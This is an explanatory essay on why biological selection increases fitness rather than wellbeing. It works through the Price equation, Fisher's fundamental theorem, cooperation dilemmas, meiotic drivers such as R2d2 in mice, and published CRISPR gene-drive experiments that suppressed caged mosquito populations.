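# Why biological selection maximizes fitness rather than wellbeing, and what follows for markets and AI

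## Fitness, wellbeing and the claim that selection yields good outcomes

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common because their carriers leave more descendants. Fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants, and wellbeing is how well its life goes for the organism itself. The two often move together, since a starving or injured animal both suffers and breeds poorly, but selection changes wellbeing only to the extent that wellbeing is connected to fitness. A parasitic wasp from Brazil shows how weak that connection can be.

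The wasp, a species of *Glyptapanteles*, lays up to 80 eggs in a young caterpillar of the moth *Thyrinteina leucocerae*. The caterpillar keeps eating and growing while the larvae feed on it from inside. After 11 to 16 days, the larvae bore out through its skin and spin cocoons beside it. The caterpillar survives. According to *Is direct bodyguard manipulation a parasitoid-induced stress sleep?*, larvae of the more recently evolved genera in the subfamily behind most such cases feed only on the host's blood and do comparatively little damage. The surviving caterpillar never eats again. It stays by the cocoons, often bent over them, swings its head violently at approaching insects, and dies about a week later, soon after the adult wasps emerge.

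*Parasitoid Increases Survival of Its Pupae by Inducing Hosts to Fight Predators* (Grosman, Janssen and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the guarding helps the wasps. In the laboratory, 17 of 19 parasitized caterpillars lashed out at a predatory bug, compared with one of 20 unparasitized ones. Because wasps might prefer caterpillars that already behave oddly, the researchers split each batch of moth eggs and exposed only one part to wasps. Outdoors, they attached 118 batches of cocoons to guava trees and removed the caterpillar from 43% of them. Wasps in the unguarded batches died at about twice the rate of those in the guarded ones. How the wasps change the caterpillar's behaviour remains unknown, though *Mind Control*, an article on how parasites alter insect behaviour, reports that one or two larvae stay behind in the caterpillar while their siblings pupate.

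Darwin wrote about a related family of wasps in a letter to the American botanist Asa Gray (Darwin Correspondence Project, *To Asa Gray 22 May 1860*). He could not persuade himself that a benevolent and omnipotent God had designed them to feed inside living caterpillars. "There seems to me too much misery in the world," he wrote. Selection explains the wasps without a designer. A wasp gene that makes the guarding more reliable ends up in more surviving wasps. The caterpillar's fate affects that number only because the caterpillar must be alive to guard.

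This example is limited because caterpillars may not feel anything, and because one animal benefits while another is harmed, so the caterpillar loses its own fitness along with whatever wellbeing it had. But what increases an animal's fitness can also reduce that same animal's wellbeing. Explaining why requires a more precise definition of selection.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while all three hold.

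He deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open. It can be genetic or cultural, as long as parents and offspring correlate. He also chose not to require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. He chose not to require organisms either, and went on to discuss selection among molecules, cells and whole populations.

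An experiment by the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues was at the bottom of that scale. They mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, and under some conditions a variant copied faster than the original and took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. This was selection in the full sense, although nothing in the test tube had any wellbeing to improve or harm.

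Software can also meet Lewontin's conditions. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a population of neural networks that produce imperfect copies of themselves. A network's expected number of surviving offspring depends on how accurately it classifies a set of test examples and on how many of its copies still run. People chose accuracy as a criterion for these networks, whereas nobody chose the criteria for the wasps. The conditions cover both cases because they don't specify who or what sets the criteria for success.

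Fitness is therefore not a goal of the process. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* distinguishes two easily confused uses of the word. In the first, fitness describes a mechanism by which traits that raise the number of reproducing offspring spread. In the second, fitness is an ultimate objective that explains why an organism's parts work together as they do. The three conditions support only the first use.

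The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects several exceptions that philosophers have found to Lewontin's conditions. A variant can spread even if it leaves the same number of offspring as another, because its generations are shorter. A population can also meet all three conditions without changing, when selection holds several variants in balance. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) responded to such problems with two new formulations, one for each of the two purposes he thought a summary of the conditions could serve.

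The philosopher Samir Okasha found a gap that is more important outside biology. Some carriers of a trait may have many offspring that do not resemble them, while other carriers have few offspring that do. The trait may then fail to spread, even though it is correlated with reproductive success and offspring generally resemble their parents. Okasha therefore required a correlation between how many offspring a parent has and the character of those offspring. A firm that grows quickly but cannot pass on whatever made it grow would not meet this requirement.

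### Fitness of organisms and of genes

Fitness is expected success in leaving copies or descendants, and biologists measure it in several ways. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define an organism's absolute fitness, W, as its expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle. Relative fitness, w, compares types within a population. If an asexual type makes up a fraction p of the population now, its expected fraction in the next generation is

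p′ = p × w / w̄

where w̄ is the population's average relative fitness. Take two types that start at half each, with fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0. The average is 1.05, so the fitter type goes from 50% to about 52.4% in one generation. After fifty generations it makes up more than 99%.

Fitness has to mean the expected number of offspring, not the actual number. A healthy animal that lightning kills before it breeds was still fit. If fitness were the actual number, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* discusses this old complaint at length. Most philosophers of biology answer it by treating fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. Even the expected number is sometimes too crude, because it ignores variation from year to year. A line that doubles every year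 is four times its original size after two years, while a line that alternates between one offspring and three per parent also averages two but only triples.

Fitness also depends on when organisms reproduce, so a fitter organism can have a shorter life. Smith and colleagues consider organisms that give birth at rate b and die at rate d. Each has b/d offspring on average over its lifetime, and its lineage grows at rate b − d. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, each organism has two offspring on average and its lineage grows at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. If both rates double, each organism still has two offspring on average, but it lives half as long on average and its lineage grows twice as fast. After a disaster that has killed much of the population, the short-lived type will spread.

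Genes have fitness too. A gene usually multiplies when its carrier reproduces, so the gene's success mostly follows the carrier's. But *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) reviews stretches of DNA that raise their own rate of transmission while doing nothing for the carrier, or harming it. Biologists sometimes describe such genes as if they had aims. Richard Dawkins, who did most to popularize this shorthand, warned against taking it literally in a passage quoted in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*.

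Dawkins also introduced the term replicator for anything of which there are copies. A useful replicator, such as a gene, passes its differences on to those copies. The level of selection is a separate concept, referring to the kind of unit whose differences in reproduction drive the change, whether genes, cells, organisms, groups or firms. *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) gives the example of a herd in which the faster deer escape their predators. Selection acts at the level of the whole deer, because whole deer outrun wolves or fail to, although the genes are what persist.

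Inclusive fitness is another measure, which covers animals that help their relatives. It is an organism's own reproductive success, excluding whatever is due to the behaviour of others, plus the effects of its behaviour on others' reproductive success, each weighted by how closely the two are related. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) explains that this sum makes sense only if the effects add together and each depends on the actor alone. Real populations are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, but they come close when selection is weak in a particular way.

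### Wellbeing

None of these quantities measures how good an animal's life is for the animal. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself, unlike wealth, which is good only for what it brings. Philosophers generally group theories of wellbeing into three families.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and believed they were real. Many people would refuse to plug in, and conclude that something besides experience must matter. Desire theorists say that wellbeing consists in getting what you want, so the machine fails someone who wants to write a novel because they never actually write one. Derek Parfit challenged this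 view with a case in which a free and plentiful drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it would satisfy many desires but seems to do the addict no good. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even apart from enjoyment or desire, a view that critics call élitist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* reviews these debates and argues that philosophers now dismiss hedonism too quickly.

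The argument about selection hardly depends on which of the three accounts of wellbeing is right, because nothing in Lewontin's conditions corresponds to any of them. A trait that raises fitness can bring more pain, a craving that the animal will mostly fail to satisfy, or a shorter life with less time for friendship and knowledge. Perfectionism, a view with roots in Aristotle, holds that things are good for a creature when they perfect its nature. It is the one account that might seem to tie wellbeing to fitness, because if selection shaped that nature, leaving descendants might perfect it. But Aristotle located the human good in exercising reason well, and few people think a life is bad because it is childless.

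The balance of good and bad experience is the most practical measure of wellbeing, since it applies to any animal that can feel, including those with no projects or friends. The choice of theory matters more for markets. Economists came to define wellbeing as satisfied preferences largely because people's choices can reveal their preferences, while pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. Someone who accepts that definition will treat a purchase as stronger evidence of wellbeing than a hedonist would.

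### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that selection works may mean that it produces well-adapted things, that it produces things that fare well, or that whatever it produces is good.

It is largely true that selection produces well-adapted things, though this happens less automatically than it sounds. When soot darkened English trees, dark peppered moths became more common, but dark moths had existed before and no new structure appeared. In Darwin's finches, by contrast, repeated selection built beak shapes beyond the range of the ancestral population. Even when selection builds something intricate, the benefit may go to another organism. The caterpillar's head-swinging, for example, is an effective defence, but it protects wasps rather than the caterpillar.

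The claim that selection produces things that fare well assumes a correlation between fitness and wellbeing. It holds to the extent that the traits that help a creature leave descendants also make its life better. Health often does this, but a lifelong state of alarm might help a creature leave descendants without improving its life. The correlation can differ from trait to trait and reverse when the environment changes, so a general argument about how selection works cannot establish it.

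To say that whatever selection produces is good is to make a moral claim. Philosophers distinguish what is good from what is good for someone. A painting's serenity, for example, may be good without being good for the painting. Welfarists, who think that only wellbeing has value, can accept the moral claim only if selection leaves everyone it affects, including those it eliminates, better off on balance. Someone who values complexity or intelligence for its own sake could accept it even if the survivors were miserable, but would need an ethical argument for ranking these above wellbeing. The fact that complex or intelligent things have spread does not provide one.

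The claim that selection among firms and AI systems yields good outcomes comes most prominently from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and wants to speed up technological and market competition without steering it. Biology is relevant to this claim only if firms and AI systems differ in ways that affect how fast they spread, and pass those differences on. Even then, it would support the claim only if the traits that make them spread also make lives go better.

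## What selection increases: Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

Selection raises the average of a trait that correlates positively with fitness and lowers it if the correlation is negative. George Price found an exact formula for this change, which applies to any trait that can be scored numerically, including antler size and wellbeing.

### The Price equation

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the formula by comparing parents with their offspring. Each parent has a trait value z and leaves w offspring, whose average trait value is z + Δz. If offspring match their parent exactly, Δz is zero. E denotes an average over all the parents, and z̄ and w̄ are their average trait value and average fitness.

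A parent with six offspring contributes twice as much to the next generation's average as a parent with three. Each parent's weight is therefore its relative fitness, w/w̄, and the offspring's average is

E[(w/w̄)(z + Δz)]

Subtracting the parents' average gives the change:

Δz̄ = E[(w/w̄) z] − z̄ + E[(w/w̄) Δz]

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since relative fitness averages 1, the first two terms on the right are the covariance of relative fitness and the trait:

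Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄) Δz]

This is the Price equation. The covariance is the change due to selection, and it is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term is the change during transmission, from mutation, imperfect inheritance and anything in the environment that makes offspring differ from their parents.

The equation is an identity derived without biological assumptions, so it cannot predict by itself how a trait will change. That requires measuring or modelling its two terms. Some critics call the equation vacuous for this reason. Gardner argues that it is useful as a general definition of selection, which no model of a particular population can supply.

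### Wellbeing as the trait

Let z be wellbeing, and take an asexual population with two types in equal numbers. One type has a fitness of 3 and a wellbeing of 2, perhaps because constant anxiety helps it avoid predators. The other has a fitness of 1 and a wellbeing of 8. Average fitness is 2 and average wellbeing is 5.

Fitness times wellbeing is 6 for the anxious type and 8 for the calm type, for an average of 7. The covariance of fitness and wellbeing is therefore 7 − (2 × 5) = −3, and dividing by the average fitness gives −1.5. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the transmission term is zero and average wellbeing falls from 5 to 3.5. Counting the offspring gives the same result, since three quarters are anxious and one quarter are calm, and (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 8) = 3.5. Over the same generation, average fitness rises from 2 to 2.5. One generation later, the anxious type makes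 up 90% of the population and average wellbeing falls to 2.6.

Price also wrote the selection term as a slope multiplied by a variance. In the example, each extra point of wellbeing goes with a relative fitness lower by 1/6. The variance of wellbeing is 9, so the selection term is again 9 × −1/6 = −1.5. Selection has no direct effect on wellbeing if either the slope or the variance is zero. If all the animals in a population suffer equally, for instance, the variance is zero and selection does not reduce their suffering, however bad it is.

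The slope measures association and doesn't have to reflect a cause. A gene might raise fertility and, by a separate chemical route, cause chronic pain. The pain would then spread as a correlated trait, without contributing to fitness.

The transmission term can cancel or outweigh selection. Suppose the two types differ in wellbeing only through luck, so the offspring of both types average 5. The selection term is still −1.5. But the anxious parents' offspring are better off than their parents by 3 points, and the calm parents' offspring are worse off by 3. The transmission term is therefore (0.75 × 3) − (0.25 × 3) = 1.5, and average wellbeing stays at 5. For this reason, biologists who study natural selection usually apply the equation to the heritable part of a trait. Now suppose wellbeing is fully inherited, but a milder climate raises every offspring's wellbeing by 2 points. Average wellbeing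 rises by 0.5 points even though selection lowered it by 1.5. Someone who saw only the total might credit selection with an improvement caused by the climate.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fitness is a trait too, so it can take the place of z. The covariance of relative fitness with fitness is the variance of fitness divided by its average:

Cov(w/w̄, w) = Var(w)/w̄

In the example, the variance is 1 and the average is 2. Dividing the variance by the average gives 0.5, which is the rise in average fitness from 2 to 2.5. Variance is never negative, so selection appears to raise average fitness whenever organisms differ in fitness and to leave it unchanged otherwise.

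The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a version of this result in 1930, long before Price's equation. He called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, which some effective accelerationists now appeal to. Fisher's version covers sexual populations, in which offspring inherit a new combination of genes instead of a copy of either parent's. He therefore counted only the additive genetic variance in fitness. To calculate it, one assigns each gene variant a fixed average effect on fitness, chosen so that the sum of each organism's effects matches its actual fitness as closely as possible across the population. The additive genetic variance is the variance of those sums.

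Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher meant his theorem to describe only the part of the change in a population's average fitness that is due to natural selection. For decades biologists had taken it to describe the total change. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, recounts how they first accepted the theorem uncritically, then rejected it when simple models showed that average fitness could fall. Price attributed both reactions to the misreading, which he blamed on Fisher's writing, where he found "a truly astonishing number of obscurities".

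Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, gives a short derivation of the split. Average fitness is a sum over genes, in which each gene contributes its frequency p multiplied by its average effect b. When both change, the change in the product is

Δ(bp) = bΔp + p′Δb

where p′ is the new frequency. The first term is what would have happened if genes had changed in frequency while their effects stayed the same. Summed over all genes, it equals the additive genetic variance (divided by average fitness, when generations are discrete). Fisher's theorem is about this term alone. The second term contains every change in what the genes do for their carriers, whether it comes from the climate, from other species, from crowding or from the other genes in the population. Fisher called all of this change in the environment. Frank compares the procedure to isolating gravity from the actual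 path of a falling body, which also depends on friction and on where the body started.

Price was disappointed with the theorem he had rescued. He wrote that selection always improves a population's fitness for the conditions of a moment ago, but the conditions keep changing, and the standard of fitness changes with them. By any fixed standard, average fitness is about as likely to fall under selection as to rise.

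In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen (2018) argues that Price undervalued the theorem. Fisher's purpose was to separate selection from everything else, so Grafen doesn't consider the theorem's omissions a defect. In one of his examples, a gene has two variants, A1 and A2. At the start, 20% of the population carry two copies of A1, 40% carry one of each and 40% carry two copies of A2, with fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. Average fitness rises in the first year by 0.007 if the organisms mate at random and by 0.022 if each fertilizes itself. A1 spreads equally fast in both cases, and Fisher's term is 0.011 in both. The rest of the change comes from how mating sorts the variants into pairs, which would also shift the average of a trait such as height in a population with no fitness differences.

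### How average fitness can fall

Cooperation provides the simplest case of selection lowering average fitness. Let p be the share of cooperators in a large population. Cooperators produce a benefit that everyone shares, worth 3p offspring to each organism, and each cooperator pays a cost of one offspring. With a baseline of five offspring, fitness is

5 + 3p − 1 for a cooperator, and 5 + 3p for a defector.

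Defectors always have one more offspring than cooperators, so their share grows. Average fitness is 5 + 2p, where p is the share of cooperators, so it falls from 7 when everyone cooperates to 5 when nobody does.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.97 | 7.97 | 6.98 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 6.50 | 6.00 |
| 1% | 4.03 | 5.03 | 5.02 |

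Going from the top row to the bottom takes roughly 55 generations, and Fisher's theorem holds in every one. When half the population cooperates, the variance in fitness is 0.25 and the average is 6, so the theorem accounts for a gain of 0.25/6, or about 0.042. But the share of cooperators drops from 50% to 45.8%, which reduces every organism's offspring by 0.125. Average fitness therefore falls by 0.083. The loss from the worsening social environment is three times the gain at every value of p between 0 and 1. Gardner describes the same pattern in general terms, with selfish individuals doing better than their neighbours, so that selfishness spreads and everyone ends up with worse neighbours.

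Suppose that in this example each organism's wellbeing equals its fitness, so the fittest in every generation are also the happiest. The covariance in the Price equation is then positive in every generation, yet average wellbeing still falls from 7 to 5. Selection makes the population less cooperative, but the decline in wellbeing appears in the transmission term because each generation is born into a less cooperative population than its parents were. So even a perfect correlation between fitness and wellbeing doesn't guarantee that selection makes a population better off. The correlation compares individuals living at the same time, and a trait can help its carrier while harming everyone, including the carrier's descendants.

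Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, shows that non-cooperation is its evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can displace it once everybody follows it. This depends on invasion fitness, which is how well a rare variant does in a population of the existing type, and not on the population's average fitness. A lone defector among cooperators has 8 offspring to their 7, while a lone cooperator among defectors has 4 to their 5.

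The result depends on who receives the benefit. If cooperators mostly interact with other cooperators, as they may when relatives live together, they receive more of it than defectors do. William Hamilton's rule for such cases is that a costly trait spreads when the benefit to others, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost to the carrier. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperation wins if relatedness is above one third, as it is between full siblings. (A version of the Price equation for groups describes the same effect in another way.)

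Average fitness can also fall without any social interaction, because a gene that helped a parent may do harm in the new combination that the offspring receives. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* discusses a population in which every organism carries one copy each of two gene variants, A and B, which is the fittest combination available. Random mating turns the next generation into 25% AA, 50% AB and 25% BB, so half of the offspring are less fit than their parents. In 1964, the geneticist Patrick Moran showed that models with two or more interacting genes can produce a sustained decline in average fitness.

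Mutation and a changing environment also work against the gains from selection. Fisher added an equation for the total change ten pages after his theorem, which Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, brought back into discussion:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

Here M is average fitness, measured as births minus deaths, W is the additive genetic variance in fitness, and D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates. M/C represents crowding, where C is a constant. Price pointed out that M has to stay near zero in the long run, because otherwise the species would die out or overrun the earth. Selection can therefore raise fitness continually while average fitness stays about the same.

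In Grafen's extension of the model, the best value of a trait, such as fur thickness, moves steadily in one direction. The population evolves toward it but settles at a constant distance behind. This distance is larger when the environment changes faster and smaller when mutation supplies more variation. But mutation also scatters individuals around the population's average, which puts many of them further from the best value.

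### Do organisms maximize fitness?

Biologists who study animal behaviour routinely assume that animals act as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, and this gives them useful predictions. Most population geneticists doubt that theory justifies the assumption. Birch found that the two groups often mean different things by fitness maximization. Selection does not always maximize a population's average fitness, since it can replace cooperators with defectors even when this lowers the average. That result is still consistent with individuals maximizing their own fitness, because once everyone defects, each organism is doing the best it can given what the others do.

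Gardner defends the claim about individuals using Fisher's theorem. He argues that the theorem isolates the part of evolution that produces adaptation, and that this part always acts to increase individual fitness. In his example, selfishness spreads. Expecting organisms to look designed for their own reproduction leads to that prediction, while expecting adaptations to serve the species leads to the opposite one. Where relatives interact, Gardner replaces individual fitness with inclusive fitness. He doesn't claim that organisms are perfect, only that they look designed for this purpose, as even a broken watch looks designed to tell time.

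The mathematician Warren Ewens and Birch accept the theorem but deny that Fisher's term is the change caused by selection. Selection changes how common genes are, which often changes what those genes do for their carriers, and Fisher's term leaves out this second change. In the cooperator example, selection caused the loss of 0.125 just as much as it caused the gain of 0.042. Ewens interprets Fisher's term more modestly, as the part of the change that one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. Grafen's example with two mating systems fits Ewens's interpretation as well as it fits Grafen's own.

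Samir Okasha suggests a compromise, in which Fisher's term is the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch objects that when genes interact, or when their effects depend on how common they are, selection necessarily alters the environment in Fisher's broad sense. Grafen replies to the sceptics that, as Darwin assumed, selection works without foresight, so its effect should be measured at the moment it acts and later consequences should be counted separately.

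Both camps accept the arithmetic but disagree about which consequences to attribute to selection. Frank sees no resolution and recommends understanding both views. Gardner and Grafen's accounting is better for predicting which variant will spread next. The sceptics' accounting is more relevant to how well the members of a population fare, because organisms are affected by the total change.

A separate argument concerns where evolution ends up. Grafen proved links between gene frequencies and optimal behaviour. For example, if every organism behaves optimally, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no feasible alternative would do better. Birch replies that this state need not last. The population of AB organisms is in this state but leaves it after one round of mating. The links also don't show that selection moves populations towards such a state. In some species,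 three types beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and each successive winner is no closer to an optimum than the last.

The case for maximization is stronger over long periods because new mutations can remove genetic obstacles, for instance by producing a single gene variant that does alone what A and B did together. Van Cleve reviews proofs that the states which resist all new mutations are those in which organisms follow evolutionarily stable strategies. But the environment has to stay stable long enough for the right mutations to appear and spread, and no theorem can guarantee that. In *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem*, Okasha concludes that selection moves populations toward higher fitness only under particular conditions, and that Fisher's theorem makes it an optimizing process only in a weak sense.

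The two sides now disagree less about what biologists can reasonably assume in practice. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept the technical difficulties but defend the maximization of inclusive fitness as an approximation that social biology could hardly do without. Birch wants researchers to identify the conditions under which selection maximizes fitness, and then check whether a given trait evolved under them.

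"Selection maximizes fitness" is therefore true of competition between variants. Selection makes heritable traits more common when their carriers are leaving more descendants than their rivals. If conditions stay stable and the right mutations arise, organisms end up with traits close to the best available response to what others are doing, counting effects on relatives when relatives interact. In this sense the defectors in the example maximize their fitness, even though each has five offspring and would have had seven if everyone had cooperated.

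## Genes that spread at the expense of their carriers

A gene's success mostly depends on its carrier's because of how animals and plants make eggs and sperm. An animal has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, puts one of the two into each egg or sperm, and each copy has a 50% chance of reaching any given offspring. As long as the chances are equal, a variant that makes its carrier less fertile also leaves fewer copies of itself.

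A driving gene ends up in more than half of its carrier's offspring. In females, meiosis produces one egg and small cells called polar bodies, which die. A chromosome that tends to end up in the egg gets into more offspring. In males, all four products of meiosis normally become sperm, and drivers usually gain by destroying the sperm that lack them. Biologists call both meiotic drive, although some reserve the term for distortion during meiosis itself.

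### When a driver spreads

Suppose a driver reaches a fraction k of its carrier's offspring and lowers the carrier's fertility by a fraction c. While the driver is rare, nearly every carrier has a single copy and mates with a non-carrier. In a population of constant size, an animal has two offspring on average, so an ordinary gene copy replaces itself with one copy. A carrier of the driver has 2(1 − c) offspring, and a fraction k of them inherit it. One copy becomes 2k(1 − c) copies, and the driver spreads if

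k(1 − c) > 1/2

With k = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the left side is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The driver multiplies by 1.26 each generation, doubling about every three, even though its carriers have 30% fewer offspring than their neighbours. At k = 0.9, it would spread as long as it reduced its carriers' offspring by less than about 44%.

The Price equation separates the effect of selection among organisms from the effect of biased transmission. For each carrier, lower fertility changes the driver's frequency by −c/2, or −0.15, and biased transmission changes it by (1 − c)(k − 1/2), or +0.28. The driver therefore spreads even though selection among organisms works against it the whole time.

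### R2d2 in house mice

Geneticists found the best-documented case in mammals by accident. They had crossed eight inbred strains of mice to create a population in which each strain should contribute 12.5% of the DNA at every position. But one strain, descended from wild mice, contributed 22% on part of chromosome 2. In a related population with more outbreeding, its share there reached 55% by the eighth generation.

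*A Multi-Megabase Copy Number Gain Causes Maternal Transmission Ratio Distortion* (Didion, Morgan and colleagues, 2015) traced the excess to mothers. The study examined 5,499 pups from 18 crosses in which one parent carried one copy of the favoured version and one of the other. Fathers passed on the two versions almost equally, 930 times to 929. Mothers passed on the favoured version 2,423 times and the other 1,217 times, so 67% of their pups inherited the favoured version. That rate ranged from 50%, meaning no distortion, to about 95%, depending on the rest of the mother's genome.

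The favoured version contains many repeats of a DNA segment 127,000 letters long. Strains with the distortion had at least 24 copies of the segment, and strains without it had one or two. The researchers named the site of the extra copies R2d2, for "responder to drive". They proved that the repeats were responsible using a female in which one chromosome had dropped from 33 copies to 11 while the surrounding DNA stayed the same. Her daughters with the full set passed it to 78% of their pups. Her daughters with the shortened set passed it to 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from half, and had larger litters (9.4 pups against 6.8). But losing copies does not always restore fair inheritance. Chesler, Gatti and colleagues (2016), in *Diversity Outbred Mice at 21*, tested another version with fewer copies, and 159 pups still inherited it, while 108 inherited its rival.

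*R2d2 Drives Selfish Sweeps in the House Mouse* (Didion, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) reports that mothers with distorted transmission averaged 6.5 pups per litter, compared with 8.1 for all other mothers, including those with two copies of R2d2 and those whose other genes prevented the drive. Some of the missing pups are embryos that die because the egg kept both versions of chromosome 2. But embryo deaths cannot explain the whole distortion, because they cannot increase the number of pups that carry R2d2. In one generation that Didion and colleagues studied in 2015, mothers with distorted transmission had about 4.5 such pups per litter, compared with 3.8 for carriers with fair transmission.

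In the laboratory, R2d2's frequency in the outbred population rose from 18% to 62% in 13 generations, while in a thousand simulations of chance alone it ended between 3% and 26%. In another line it rose from 50% to 100% in 15 generations, which would typically take 184 generations by chance. These figures overstate how well R2d2 would do elsewhere, because the breeders took the same number of offspring from every mating pair, which erased most of the disadvantage of small litters. The breeders also had to intervene to save the other strains' variants on chromosome 2. According to Chesler and colleagues, the breeders tested the parents and bred against R2d2 from generation 13, and it took until generation 22 to remove it.

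Among 396 wild mice, mostly from Europe, Didion and colleagues found R2d2 at an average frequency of 14%. Mice from distant populations shared an unusually long stretch of identical DNA around it, which suggests that it had spread quickly from a single origin. To ask why it had not taken over, the researchers used a version of the spread condition for drive through mothers only. With transmission m from mothers and a cost s to carriers, a driver is expected to take over when

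½(1 − s)(1 + 2m) > 1

The estimates for R2d2 are about 0.7 for m and 0.2 for s, which give 0.96, just below the 1 needed to spread. This formula also charges the cost to fathers, though the measured loss was in mothers' litters. If fathers pay nothing, a rare copy multiplies by ½ + m(1 − s), or 1.06, and R2d2 should spread slowly. Both results are close to 1, and genes elsewhere in the genome can move R2d2 across that threshold by changing m.

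### Transposable elements and mitochondrial genes

R2d2 competes with the other version of the same stretch of chromosome, whereas transposable elements can multiply within a single carrier's cells. They are DNA sequences that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. They make up 30–80% of the genome in many animals and plants, according to Ågren and Clark, and a little under half of the human genome. The Norway spruce has about as many genes as thale cress, a small weed, but its genome is some 100 times larger because transposable elements have accumulated in it. Most insertions do little harm, and a few have helped their carriers, but one that lands in an important gene can disable it. Insertions have caused haemophilia and cancer in people. Elements that disrupt vital genes tend to disappear along with their carriers, so the ones we find today make insertions look less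 harmful than they are.

Genes that pass through only one sex can harm the other. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own genes, which children inherit from their mothers. A mitochondrial mutation that harms only sons is passed on no less often, because sons would not have passed it on anyway. One such mutation causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, an eye disease that mainly affects men. Ågren and Clark report that one of the young women who emigrated from France to Quebec in the 17th century carried the mutation, and that it spread among her many descendants.

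### Driving sex chromosomes and extinction

A driver on a sex chromosome also changes the ratio of males to females. In mammals and fruit flies, a sperm with an X chromosome produces a daughter and a sperm with a Y produces a son. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1967 that a Y chromosome present in all of its carrier's working sperm could wipe out a population.

A simple version of his argument starts with 1,000 females and 1,000 males, and one of the males has a driving Y. Each female mates once, with a random male, and has four offspring. An ordinary father has two sons and two daughters per mate. A father with the driving Y also has four offspring per mate, but all of them are sons that inherit it, so the ratio of driving to ordinary Y chromosomes doubles every generation. At first the population nearly doubles every generation too. By generation 10, about half of the males have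 the driving Y and the number of females has peaked at roughly 420,000. By generation 15, about 2,700 females remain, and by generation 18 there are none.

A driving X produces extra daughters, so the population grows at first and only later runs short of males. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, reran Hamilton's model with X chromosomes of different strengths. When all of a driving male's working sperm carried the X, the population soon died out. At 90% and 80% it died out more slowly, at 75% it settled at a constant size, and at 70% and 60% it kept growing. The threshold for extinction depends on how many females a male can fertilize and how many offspring each female has, and in the other cases they tried it was higher than 75%.

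Fisher, White and colleagues (2025) point out in *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency* that extinctions of this kind are hard to verify in the wild. The clearest demonstrations that a driving gene can destroy a population come from drivers that people built.

### Engineered gene drives

Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, built a gene drive for *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that transmits malaria. The drive is a DNA construct that produces an enzyme that cuts the matching site on the other chromosome. The cell repairs the cut using the construct as a template, so a mosquito that inherited one copy passes it to nearly all of its eggs or sperm. The site is in *doublesex*, a gene that females need to develop normally. Females with two copies can neither bite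 nor lay eggs, while males remain fertile.

Males with one copy passed it to 96% of their offspring, and females with one copy passed it to 99% but had about half the normal fertility. Averaged over the sexes, k(1 − c) is about (0.96 + 0.99 × 0.5)/2, or 0.73, well above one half. The researchers put 150 male carriers into each of two cages with 450 ordinary mosquitoes. Both populations collapsed when they produced no eggs, one at generation 8 and the other at generation 12.

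*Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* (Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues, 2021) tested the same construct under harder conditions. Generations overlapped, and the cages had room for swarming and separate places to rest and feed. All four populations that received the construct died out within 245 to 311 days, while the two control populations persisted. The researchers found no mutation that both blocked the construct and left *doublesex* working.

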